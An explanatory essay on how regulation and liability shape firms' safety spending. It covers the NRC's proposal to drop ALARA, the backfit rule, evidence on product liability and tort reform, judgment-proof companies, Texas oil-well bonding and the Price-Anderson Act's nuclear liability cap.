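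In its July 2026 proposal *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the NRC says that the amount licensees will pay to avoid a dose varies widely and is generally well above the agency's own figure. This is unusually direct evidence that firms under such a test spend more than it requires.

It is less clear that ALARA is the reason. The NRC blames the rule, arguing that the threat of enforcement turned "reasonable" into an expectation that licensees would use any available means of reducing doses. But plants also have their own reasons to reduce doses. A skilled welder who reaches 5 rem can't do more radiation work that year, and an industry body compares plants by total worker dose. The average total dose to workers at an American reactor has fallen by more than 80% since the early 1980s, partly because maintenance shutdowns became shorter.

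### New demands on existing reactors

The NRC has a separate test for new requirements on plants it has already licensed. Under its "backfit" rule, a new requirement must substantially increase safety, and the increase must justify the cost. This reverses the burden in *Edwards*, because the regulator has to show that the measure is worth the money. The main exceptions are measures that the NRC considers necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, for which it doesn't consider cost.

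A rare disaster shows how much the burden of proof matters. Suppose a filter costs $15 million, and the reactor will run for another 20 years. In a meltdown, the filter would prevent 5 million person-rem of exposure, worth $26 billion at the NRC's price. If a meltdown has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year, the filter's expected benefit is

$26 billion × 1/100,000 × 20 = $5.2 million,

and the filter fails the test. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the benefit is $52 million, and it passes easily. The break-even point is about 1 in 35,000. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with five meltdowns at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one in 4,000, but those reactors differed in design and operation from most American ones today. The operating record therefore can't show which side of the line a particular plant is on. With a disproportion factor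 of 10, the filter would be required unless the chance was below about 1 in 350,000.

The NRC faced this choice after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In 2012, its staff recommended requiring American reactors of similar design to have filtered vents, which release pressure from the containment building while trapping much of the radioactive material. The staff acknowledged that the benefits they could quantify did not cover the cost, and relied on other factors, including uncertainty about how a severe accident would unfold. The commissioners ordered stronger vents without requiring filters, and in 2015 they dropped the idea of a filter rule. By contrast, the NRC treated portable pumps and generators for long power failures as necessary for adequate protection, so it ordered them for every plant without a cost-benefit test.

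The backfit test therefore probably reduces spending to prevent rare disasters. The size of the reduction depends largely on what the commissioners classify as adequate protection, a judgment they make without weighing costs against benefits.

### The proposal to drop ALARA

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA. It also told the agency to consider "determinate" limits, fixed doses below which licensees would not have to do anything more. The NRC responded on July 1, 2026, with a proposal to keep the linear model and remove ALARA from its regulations. The comment period closed on August 31, and the proposal could take effect early in 2027, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA,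 as McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*.

The NRC rejected a system built only on determinate limits because the evidence doesn't support a safe threshold. It cites a 2020 analysis suggesting that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, far below the 5 rem annual limit for workers. Keeping the linear model also makes the rule easier to defend in court, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026).

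The NRC would replace ALARA with a "graded approach" that requires stricter precautions at set doses as a worker gets closer to the limit. These would start with measures such as training and monitoring and could extend to extra shielding and work planning. The standard annual limits of 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for the public would stay, but workers could exceed certain annual limits if their doses over several years stayed within a cap, and licensees could apply for higher public limits case by case. Licensees would have to report radioactive emissions to the NRC and consider improvements at 0.025 rem a year, up from 0.01.

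The NRC argues that ALARA has no clear stopping point. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compared it to a 55 mph speed limit with a second rule to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Texas Public Radio that the principle was fair but forced companies into ever stricter measures, and that people disagree about what is reasonable. Nieh thinks the main gain will be faster design of small reactors, as data centers raise demand for electricity.

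When the NRC rejected petitions to abolish ALARA in 2021, it said that licensees only had to take reasonable measures, not achieve the lowest possible dose. It now says that this description is still correct, but that practice has drifted away from it and clarifying the rule would not be enough to fix the problem. That conclusion is open to question. The NRC already has a price per person-rem, and making it a binding stopping point would have answered the speed limit objection while keeping a reason to reduce doses below the limit.

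Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the nuclear industry, objects that dropping ALARA removes companies' incentive to keep practices that protect workers and the public. People living near nuclear facilities could also receive higher doses than they do now (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*).

The NRC's own numbers support Lyman's concern for workers. If one rem carries a 0.00058 chance of fatal cancer, a worker who receives the full 5 rem takes on a risk of about 1 in 350 for that year's work, nearly three times the level that HSE considers intolerable for workers. The NRC stresses that the linear model may overstate the risk. But under that model, which the agency has chosen to keep, the dose limit alone allows a good deal of risk, and keeping doses well below the limit is what has protected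 workers.

The NRC expects that practice to continue. Licensees could keep their current programs, and Nieh told reporters that he doesn't expect major changes at existing large reactors. Change could also be slow because ALARA appears in license conditions, contracts and internal procedures (National Law Review, *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules*, 2026).

The NRC expects its whole proposal, including the changes unrelated to ALARA, to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. That is only about $100,000 for each of the 95 or so operating reactors, even if they got all of it. The estimate leaves out effects the NRC couldn't quantify, which might include most of the savings on new designs. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that ALARA has imposed large costs, unless licensees keep spending the money after the rule is gone, in which case ALARA was not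 the main reason they were spending it.

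## Lawsuits and product liability

Unlike regulators, who mostly act before an accident, courts act after one. A firm that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to spend on safety even where no rule applies and no inspector visits. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it took enough care to avoid liability under negligence. American courts apply negligence to most accidents and strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting.

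### How each rule should work

Under strict liability, the hypothetical plant from the first section would pay the full $10 billion after a disaster. It would therefore choose to spend $23 million a year on safety, and the court would only have to measure the harm.

Under negligence, the court itself has to determine that $23 million is the right amount. If it does, the plant can spend that much and owe nothing, or spend less and pay for any disaster. Spending less would cost the plant more than $33 million a year, including expected damages, so it spends the $23 million.

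Because of the gap between $23 million and $33 million, the plant would still meet the negligence standard if it expected to pay only $3.7 billion of the $10 billion. Under strict liability, the same expectation would cut its spending to $13 million. If it expected to pay less than $3.7 billion, it would ignore the negligence standard and spend what it would under strict liability.

A finding of negligence also depends on what the court can observe. A court can easily establish whether a plant had a relief valve, but not whether its managers took warnings seriously, so the negligence rule gives a firm more reason to install the valve than to heed warnings. If the standard is unclear, some firms will spend more than the efficient amount to be sure they meet it.

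American product liability combines strict liability and negligence. A manufacturer is strictly liable for a unit that departs from the intended design, such as a brake with a cracked part. For a dangerous design, courts ask whether a safer one was available at a reasonable cost, which is close to a negligence test. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn buyers about a risk.

### Why firms expect to pay less than the harm

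Many victims never sue. The Harvard Medical Practice Study of New York hospital records from 1984 estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligent care filed a claim. In the worked example, a plant that expected to pay 2% of $10 billion would spend nothing on safety. The problem is worse for slow harms, such as a cancer that appears 20 years after a leak, than for explosions, where injured people know whom to sue.

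Courts are also slow. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, the Supreme Court did not settle the size of the punitive damages until 2008. If a firm can earn 8% a year on its money, a dollar of damages due in ten years costs it only 46 cents today. A plant under strict liability that expected a ten-year delay would spend about $15 million on safety instead of $23 million. Courts can correct for this by adding interest from the date of the accident, but not all of them do.

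Lawsuits are also expensive. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, collected estimates of how much of each dollar defendants pay reaches victims. These ranged from 37 cents in asbestos cases to 57 cents in a study of Texas claims. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that delivering a dollar to a victim takes roughly a dollar in legal and administrative expenses.

Legal costs have mixed effects on safety. A firm's own legal bills add to what it loses from an accident, which gives it more reason to be careful. But victims' legal bills make small claims not worth bringing. A firm that does $500 of harm to each of 100,000 people causes $50 million of harm but may face no lawsuits unless a lawyer can combine the claims into a class action.

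### The case against product liability

The benefit of product liability is the safety it adds beyond what buyers and regulators already bring about. Buyers avoid products they believe to be dangerous, and regulators set standards for cars, drugs and aircraft. Polinsky and Shavell argue that for widely sold products, liability probably adds little safety and its legal costs are large. The usual argument for liability is that the manufacturer is best placed to make the product safe, but they object that this doesn't show the manufacturer needs the threat of a lawsuit to do so.

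Researchers who doubt that product liability has a strong effect on safety rely mainly on studies of the 1970s and 1980s, when product lawsuits multiplied. If liability had a strong effect, accidents should have fallen faster in those years.

- **All accidents.** George Priest found no discernible effect on national accident rates. His data covered broad categories of accidents, many of which had nothing to do with a defective product.
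- **Small aircraft.** The industry's cost of paying and defending claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Andrew Craig and Robert Martin found that the rate of fatal accidents kept falling, but more slowly than before.
- **Cars.** John Graham's statistical analysis of 1950–1988 found essentially no effect on deaths. He also studied five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, and concluded that liability was not necessary for any of the improvements.
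- **Vaccines.** Richard Manning studied the vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus. Lawsuits rose from an average of 2 a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, while the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

Liability can also do harm, as it did in the vaccine case. The vaccine's price rose about twenty-fold, more than a million fewer preschool children received it, and legal costs were about $5 for every dollar of compensation.

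These studies are weak evidence about safety. Each follows a whole country or industry over time, with no comparison group unaffected by the rise in lawsuits. The slower improvement in aircraft safety could mean that manufacturers had already made the easy improvements. Martin was a lawyer for Beech Aircraft, one of the companies being sued. In a review that Polinsky and Shavell cite, Daniel Kessler and Daniel Rubinfeld call this kind of evidence "only suggestive" because regulation and other influences were changing at the same time.

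Graham's case studies are more informative because they look at what manufacturers did. He found that manufacturers made safety changes mainly because of reputation and regulators, but that lawsuits sometimes hastened a change or would have been enough to cause it. Buyers and regulators can also learn from litigation about a danger they would otherwise have missed. If they do, some of the effect attributed to market forces and regulation is due to liability.

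John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in the same journal with *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010). They argued that the evidence came nowhere near justifying removing liability for widely sold products, and that the law also matters because it lets injured people hold a firm to account. Polinsky and Shavell answered that skepticism about product liability was still justified.

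The data don't settle the disagreement. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that buyers and regulators may watch small aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines more closely than the average widely sold product, so liability may do more to improve the safety of other products. They also think the case for liability is stronger for products with few buyers. Newspapers and regulators would probably take little notice of a fault in a space heater from a small local manufacturer, for example.

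### Liability and innovation

Research spending is a better measure of safety spending than accident rates are, although it also includes work unrelated to safety. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared manufacturers with different liability costs. At low and moderate levels, firms with higher liability costs did more research and introduced more new products. At the average level in their sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. At very high levels, the effect was negative.

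The link between liability and research spending was stronger for products than for manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were responding to lawsuits over dangerous designs. The link could also arise because innovative firms attract more lawsuits. But the comparison suggests that moderate liability leads firms to redesign products, while heavy liability leads them to abandon some.

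American manufacturers of small aircraft seem to have faced heavy liability. They sold 17,811 planes in 1978 and 1,143 a decade later. The companies blamed liability for higher prices, and Cessna suspended production of most of its models in 1986. Randy Nelson and James Drews later estimated that strict liability had increased the accident rate, because fewer sales of new planes left people flying older and more dangerous ones.

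Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which bars most lawsuits against the manufacturer once an aircraft is 18 years old. Cessna then said it would restart production of three single-engine models. The age limit also allowed a better test of how liability affects accidents than the earlier studies. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared aircraft above and below the limit and found that the chance of an accident fell by about 14% when the manufacturer's liability ended. Owners flew less at night and took more precautions, such as filing flight plans.

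That result is about the care that owners take, because ending liability can't change the original design of an 18-year-old aircraft. In principle, a manufacturer that knows its liability will end after 18 years has a little less reason to build a plane that stays safe for 30, and the comparison would not detect any effect on design.

Liability can also affect firms that supply a small part of a product. In the 1980s, DuPont sold Teflon to Vitek, a company that made jaw implants. Many of the implants failed, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, whose material had cost a few cents per implant. DuPont eventually won most of these cases, but it and other large chemical companies stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants.

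Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo's *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the wave of lawsuits. Implant patents fell sharply, while the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly. For DuPont, implants were a tiny market with a large legal risk, so the cheapest precaution was to leave the market. Leaving removes the supplier's risk but doesn't make patients who need the implant safer.

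### Limits on liability and accidental deaths

American states have changed their liability laws at different times, which allows a difference-in-differences comparison. Many of these changes, known as tort reform, limit what victims can recover. *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) compared death rates across the states from 1981 to 2000, excluding motor vehicle deaths and adjusting for income, unemployment, age, alcohol consumption and other factors.

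Rubin and Shepherd estimated that the reforms as a whole were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths over the period, although limiting liability should increase deaths if liability makes firms careful. The middle column below shows their main estimates, and the last column shows the results when they allowed each state's death rate to follow its own trend.

| Reform | Change in deaths, main estimate | With separate state trends |
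|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages for pain and suffering | −3.5% | −2.2% |
| Cap on punitive damages | −0.5% | −0.4% |
| Stronger evidence required for punitive damages | −2.6% | +0.9% |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | +0.1% |
| Limits on interest for the period before judgment | −4.9% | −1.7% |
| Damages reduced by the victim's insurance payments | +4.7% | +3.6% |
| Jury may hear about those insurance payments | +2.4% | −1.2% |
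| Each defendant pays only its own share | +2.1% | −1.4% |

Rubin and Shepherd offer three possible explanations for the first column. Many defendants sell things that prevent deaths, such as medicines, safety equipment and medical care, and lower liability costs make these cheaper. They cite a study finding that some reforms increased growth in the number of emergency physicians by about 11.5%, and with more emergency physicians, fewer accidents would end in death. Victims may also be more careful when they expect less compensation. The exception is reforms that subtract a victim's insurance payments from damages, which can leave the injurer paying nothing. Rubin and Shepherd can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

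The estimates are fragile. With separate state trends, the effect of product liability limits disappears. Those limits account for about 16,800 of the 24,000 avoided deaths, so without them the total would be about 7,500. Only the rule on insurance payments still has a significant effect at the 5% level, and it increases deaths. Separate trends can also hide a real effect that builds up gradually, so the estimates that include them aren't necessarily the right ones.

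It is also odd that, in the main estimates, the largest reduction in deaths comes from limiting interest on damages, a minor change for most defendants. When Rubin and Shepherd used the political makeup of legislatures and the number of legal workers to predict which states would adopt reforms, the estimated effect of this change grew to 58% fewer deaths. That is not believable, and it suggests the estimate reflects other differences between states.

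Even if the 24,000 figure were right, it would be weak evidence about hazardous plants. Most of the deaths in the data were from causes such as falls, poisonings, drownings, suffocation and fires. In 2000, the states that required stronger evidence for punitive damages had about 37,000 such deaths, and the 15 deaths at Texas City would have added 0.04% to that number. The main explanation for the fall in deaths also would not apply to a refinery, because running one doesn't protect its neighbors the way an emergency physician protects patients.

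Researchers can also learn little about manufacturers from state comparisons because a firm that sells nationally usually makes one version of a product for every state. If a state that accounts for 2% of the firm's sales doubles its damages, the firm's expected loss rises by only 2%. In the worked example, the plant would increase its safety spending by about $200,000, or less than 1%. Researchers comparing that state with its neighbors would find no difference in the product, because all of them would get the same small improvement.

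### When several parties share the blame

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect all the damages from any one of the firms responsible, even if that firm was only 10% to blame. Victims therefore tend to pursue the richest defendant. Most states have changed this rule so that defendants pay only for their own share of the harm.

Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental death and the rule of joint and several liability*, argue that limiting each defendant to its own share of the damages can make accidents less likely, even though it seems to favor large companies and can leave victims short when the other parties cannot pay. A rich defendant then has a reason to bring the other responsible parties into court, so small firms that victims would have ignored have more reason to be careful. Carvell and colleagues found that the reform reduced death rates for many types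 of accidents, whereas Rubin and Shepherd found no statistically significant effect.

Evidence from childbirth seems to support the argument, and it measures care more closely than death counts do. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review of research, describes Iizuka's study of American hospital records from 1994 to 2007. Preventable complications fell after states ended joint and several liability, a drop the review attributes to doctors becoming more accountable. Complications rose after states capped punitive damages or changed the rule on insurance payments.

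The older rule is still useful where one firm can supervise the others. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* gives the example of a main contractor, which has a reason to check its subcontractors' work if it may have to pay for their mistakes.

How liability is shared also affects drug prescribing. *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2014) compared prescribing in states with and without caps on punitive damages, which mostly affect drug makers. Doctors wrote 2.3% more prescriptions per visit in states where drug makers faced higher liability.

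Lawyers who want punitive damages from a drug company often go easy on the doctor in return for testimony, so more liability for the company can mean less for the doctor. Higher liability for drug makers was associated with 7.4% more prescriptions in states that did not cap damages against doctors and 5.2% fewer in states that did. These are simple averages. After adjusting for other factors, Helland and colleagues report similar results for the uncapped states and little effect in the capped ones. The study measures prescribing, so it doesn't show whether drug makers spent more or less on safety.

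### Harm to strangers

Polinsky and Shavell's argument against product liability depends on customers noticing danger and buying less. They say it doesn't extend to non-customers, such as the neighbors of a chemical plant. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the first quarter of 1989, when the Exxon Valdez spill happened, to $23.6 billion in the second. Revenue also depends on oil prices, so this doesn't prove that drivers ignored the spill. But a driver who buys gasoline isn't harmed by oil on an Alaskan beach. Without liability for third-party harm, a refinery with a high risk of explosion can even sell gasoline more cheaply than a careful competitor.

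Research on pollution provides unusually direct evidence that this kind of liability affects how much firms spend to prevent harm to others. In 1998, a U.S. Supreme Court decision made it harder in some parts of the country to hold a parent company responsible for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel found in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection, compared with other subsidiaries. The cause seems to have been lower investment in pollution control, since production did not rise.

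Liability has a much weaker effect on safety spending when a firm can keep the harm hidden. DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia, and the chemical got into local drinking water. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2017), Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales examined internal documents that came out in court. They found that DuPont knew about the risk in the 1980s, when it considered and rejected ways to reduce emissions. They conclude that polluting was rational for the company given its chance of being caught.

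DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours agreed in 2017 to pay $671 million to settle about 3,500 claims over the chemical PFOA. At 8% interest, a payment of that size 33 years away would have been worth only about $53 million to managers in 1984, and less if they allowed for the chance that nobody would ever trace the chemical. DuPont controlled most of the information about the harm, so regulators, customers and courts learned about it late.

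Strict liability may also change which firms do dangerous work. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002), Anna Alberini and David Austin studied accidental releases of toxic chemicals across states. Their results are consistent with firms responding to strict liability by leaving the riskiest production to small companies, which could not pay for a large accident.

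## Bankruptcy, liability caps and required insurance

Alberini and Austin's data suggest that strict liability pushes dangerous work toward small companies, probably because of bankruptcy. A court can order a company to pay for all the harm it caused, but it can't collect more than the company owns. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay for the harm it could cause. Legislators sometimes also limit damages with a liability cap, and they can require companies to hold financial assurance, meaning insurance, a bond or assets that can pay for future harm.

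### Companies that can't pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the standard analysis. A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if the harm had been $30,000. People in that position have too little reason to be careful and too much reason to take up a dangerous activity. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of harm, because it has only $100 million to lose.

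If the hypothetical plant from the first section owns only $2 billion, it spends $6.9 million a year on safety instead of $23 million. Shavell finds that limited assets reduce safety less under negligence than under strict liability. The previous section found the same difference when firms expect to pay for only part of the harm they cause.

Insurance could in principle fill the gap, but companies with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses he would never have borne. The invented plant would spend $10 million a year on full cover and $23 million on safety, a total of $33 million. Without insurance, its safety spending and expected losses come to about $17 million, so a company that cares only about its average cost would never buy the policy. Shavell shows that a company that dislikes risk would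 buy it only if its assets were above a certain level.

This is the main argument for making insurance compulsory. How well it works depends on whether the insurer can observe the plant's precautions. If the plant must buy $10 billion of cover and its premium depends on its precautions, it spends the full $23 million on them. If the insurer can't observe them, the plant spends nothing, the yearly chance of disaster returns to 1%, and the premium rises to $100 million. The neighbors would then be in more danger than if the plant had no insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) makes this point in general form and adds that compulsory insurance can keep out companies with few assets whose work is worth doing. Requiring a company to own more assets avoids the moral hazard, since the company still loses its own money, but it keeps out even more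 small companies.

*Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard 1990) drops Shavell's assumption that safety spending does not use up the assets that victims could collect. A company pays for valves and inspectors with money that would go to victims if it went bankrupt, so safety spending is partly at their expense. If the company has a 30% chance of an accident that bankrupts it, a dollar of safety costs it 70 cents on average. Beard shows that such a company may take too much or too little care, and that richer companies aren't always more careful.

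The discount is tiny for rare disasters. A contractor with a 30% chance of doing $10 million of harm, even with proper care, has a reason to overspend on safety if its remaining assets are between $7 million and $10 million. For the invented plant, which has a 0.1% chance of disaster with proper care, the range is $9.99 billion to $10 billion. Almost any judgment-proof company that could cause a disaster will therefore spend too little.

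### Moving the risk to a smaller company

Owners also decide how many assets a company holds. In *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) argue that companies facing damages they can't pay are unlikely to choose the best scale of operation for society. A large company can also reduce what it stands to lose by having a smaller one do its dangerous work.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied whether large companies hand hazardous work to small ones when the hazard takes many years to cause disease. By the time workers fall ill, the small company that exposed them may have closed or moved its money elsewhere. The study analyzed the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability law was changing. A later version, Ringleb and Wiggins (2002), links the legal changes to substantial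 changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. This evidence is indirect, because it doesn't show that large companies handed over the work or that the new firms were less careful.

Oil companies instead contracted out less work after the Exxon Valdez spill raised their liability, according to *Liability and organizational choice* (2002). A company that hires a contractor with too little money to pay full damages may get a careless one and then have to pay for some of its accidents. According to the paper, that cost can outweigh the benefit of passing on the risk. Whether liability shifts dangerous work to small companies probably depends on whether courts can still hold the hiring company liable.

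The 1998 Supreme Court decision mentioned in the previous section, *United States v. Bestfoods*, changed this for parent companies. It concerned Superfund, the federal program that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Some appeals courts had held a parent liable if it controlled its subsidiary, or could have. The Supreme Court held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting plant itself. The ruling changed the law only in regions where courts had been stricter, so Akey and Appel could compare plants there with plants elsewhere that had the same parent or used the same chemicals.

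Besides the 5% to 9% rise in emissions, they found that the affected plants did 15% to 17% less to modify equipment and production processes to cut pollution. Operating practices such as record keeping did not change detectably. The rise in emissions and the drop in modifications were both concentrated in subsidiaries close to insolvency, as the theory predicts, because a parent's liability only matters when the subsidiary can't pay. Investors also seem to have valued the protection, since shares in the parents most exposed to the decision rose about 1% more than expected around the court hearing.

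The average Superfund cleanup costs $43 million. The EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical but recovered only a fraction of it after the company went bankrupt.

Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a much larger figure from a different study, in which each extra layer in a corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This correlation does not establish that companies are hiding pollution, because those with dirtier plants may have more layers for other reasons. The gap between 39% and Akey and Appel's 5% to 9% suggests that some do.

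### Requiring oil and gas drillers to hold a bond

Texas provides the best evidence on whether financial assurance makes companies safer. Boomhower's online appendix lists 8,235 companies that produced oil or gas there between 1996 and early 2002. A fifth of them had less than about $27,000 in yearly revenue, and 60% had less than about $251,000. An owner with so little revenue can pump a well until it is nearly dry, go bankrupt and leave the state to plug what Texas calls an orphan well. Unplugged and leaking wells can contaminate groundwater, and over 15 million people in the United States live less than a mile from an oil or gas well, according to UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*.

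In 2001, the Texas legislature extended a bonding requirement, partial since 1991, to all operators. Each company had to hold a bond or insurance that would pay for environmental damage if it couldn't. Insurers set premiums based on a company's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs, according to the American Economic Association. From March 2002, each company had to comply when it next renewed its yearly license. The state assigns the renewal months, so companies couldn't choose when to comply. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) could therefore compare companies that already had a bond with similar ones that didn't need one yet.

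Many of the smallest companies left the industry. The table shows the share of companies already producing before 1997 that exited in each year. Years run from March to February, so 2002 is the year the rule took effect.

| Size of company, by output | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
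| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The exit rate hardly changed among the largest companies. Exits in neighboring Louisiana, which had no such rule, did not jump in 2002. With Louisiana as the comparison, the rule raised the exit rate in Texas by 7.5 percentage points, close to the 6.6 points Boomhower estimated from comparable yearly data for Texas alone.

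The smallest 80% of companies also cut production by about 5% when they became bonded. Renewing a license in other years had no measurable effect on output. Some wells changed hands instead of closing. Among leases held by the smallest 60% of companies, 15.6% got a new operator in the year of the rule, compared with 9.0% in nearby years. For their best leases, the figures were 12.8% and 3.9%. Most of the production that small companies gave up went to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower thinks part of it may have cost society more than it was worth.

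Boomhower measured three kinds of environmental harm:

- **Orphan wells.** Companies leaving the industry had abandoned about 16 wells a month. After the rule, they abandoned about 3.
- **Violations of water protection rules.** These fell by a little under a quarter.
- **Blowouts.** Uncontrolled releases from wells fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% with Louisiana as the comparison.

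The evidence on orphan wells is the strongest, because Boomhower could link each well to a company and to the date when that company had to comply. For violations and blowouts, he dated the change from June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, about nine months before any company had to hold the new bond. Companies may have prepared early, but this timing leaves more room for other causes, though he found that the state's other oil and gas rule changes in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural. He also couldn't reliably match blowouts to companies, so he used statewide counts. The 51% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 97%.

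Even so, the blowout result stands out, because few studies of safety rules measure accidents this serious.

The Texas bonds are small compared with the costs they are supposed to cover. Companies that bond each well separately post $2 per foot of depth, while the state estimated in 2024 that plugging a well cost about $16 per foot on average, and $46 in one region of West Texas (Oil & Gas Watch, *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*). For a 5,000-foot well, that is a $10,000 bond against an average cost of $80,000, so an owner with no other assets loses less by abandoning the well than by plugging it. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that in May 2025 Texas had nearly 8,900 orphan wells and more than 150,000 inactive ones, and that companies could postpone plugging indefinitely. At least eight orphan wells had burst with brine since the previous October.

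These small bonds had somewhat surprisingly large effects. Bond sellers may turn away the worst operators, so that having to find a seller matters more than the size of the bond. If so, the effect came partly from keeping those operators from drilling, and larger bonds might still add a good deal to it.

Leaking wells are common and each costs little, so they are easier to insure than disasters. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance can reduce harm most for catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, because market pressure on companies is weakest there. He works for a company that insures AI, and he concedes that insurers must do enough to offset the moral hazard their cover creates. Nuclear power has the longest experience with required cover for catastrophes.

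### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, the American government wanted private companies to build nuclear reactors, but a bad accident could have bankrupted any of them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped their total liability to the public at $560 million. Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

The cap now has two layers, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The owner of each reactor site must buy $500 million of private insurance. If damage from an accident exceeds that, every reactor owner pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer would provide up to about $15 billion. A court can add a 5% surcharge to the second layer, bringing the total for both layers to just over $16 billion. Beyond that, owners owe nothing more, and Congress has promised only to consider further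 relief. In 2024, Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act, which sets the cap, to the end of 2065.

The act provides $16 billion in financial assurance, far more than a company owning a single reactor could pay, and victims of a serious accident don't have to prove that the owner was at fault. But the owner of the damaged reactor pays only the same share as the other reactor owners, so a careless owner may lose less than if it had to give up all its assets.

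Suppose a new safety system lowers a reactor's yearly chance of a disaster from 0.03% to 0.027%. With a maximum payment of $166 million, the owner saves about $5,000 a year in expected assessments. If the disaster would do $10 billion of harm off the site, the system reduces expected harm to the public by $300,000 a year. An owner is also far more likely to pay for an accident at someone else's reactor than at its own, so it has a reason to care how the other 94 reactors are run.

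### When a utility installs a safety system

*Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) simulates how the size of the assessment affects safety spending. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC ordered utilities to install systems that help operators understand an emergency, including computer displays of a reactor's key safety readings. Each utility had some freedom to choose the installation date because the NRC didn't set a single deadline.

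Waiting saves money, because the equipment gets cheaper as other utilities buy it. Waiting also leaves the reactor slightly more dangerous in the meantime. In the simulation, the utility picks the date that is best for its own finances, under these assumptions:

- The system lowers the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%.
- It costs $17 million at first, and half of that falls by 10% a year.
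- State regulators let the utility earn a return on 90% of the investment through its electricity prices.
- An accident costs the utility $100 million a year that it can't recover, mostly from buying replacement power.
- The utility pays the full assessment after an accident and can't pass it on to customers.
- The utility discounts future money at 3% a year, after inflation.

At the time, the act provided about $660 million: $160 million of private insurance and a $5 million assessment on each of about 100 reactors. Bills before Congress would have raised the assessment to $10 million, to $100 million, or to whatever the damage required. The table shows how many years after the order a utility would install the system. Each column gives the results for a different discount on the assessment for owners that have installed it.

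| Maximum assessment per reactor | No discount | 10% discount | 20% discount | 30% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 3.81 | 3.75 | 3.69 | 3.64 |
| $45 million | 3.65 | 3.16 | 2.70 | 2.26 |
| $65 million | 3.58 | 2.88 | 2.24 | 1.65 |
| $105 million | 3.43 | 2.35 | 1.40 | 0.54 |

Multiplying the assessment by 21 brings installation forward by less than five months. Adding a 30% discount at the higher amount brings it forward by almost three more years.

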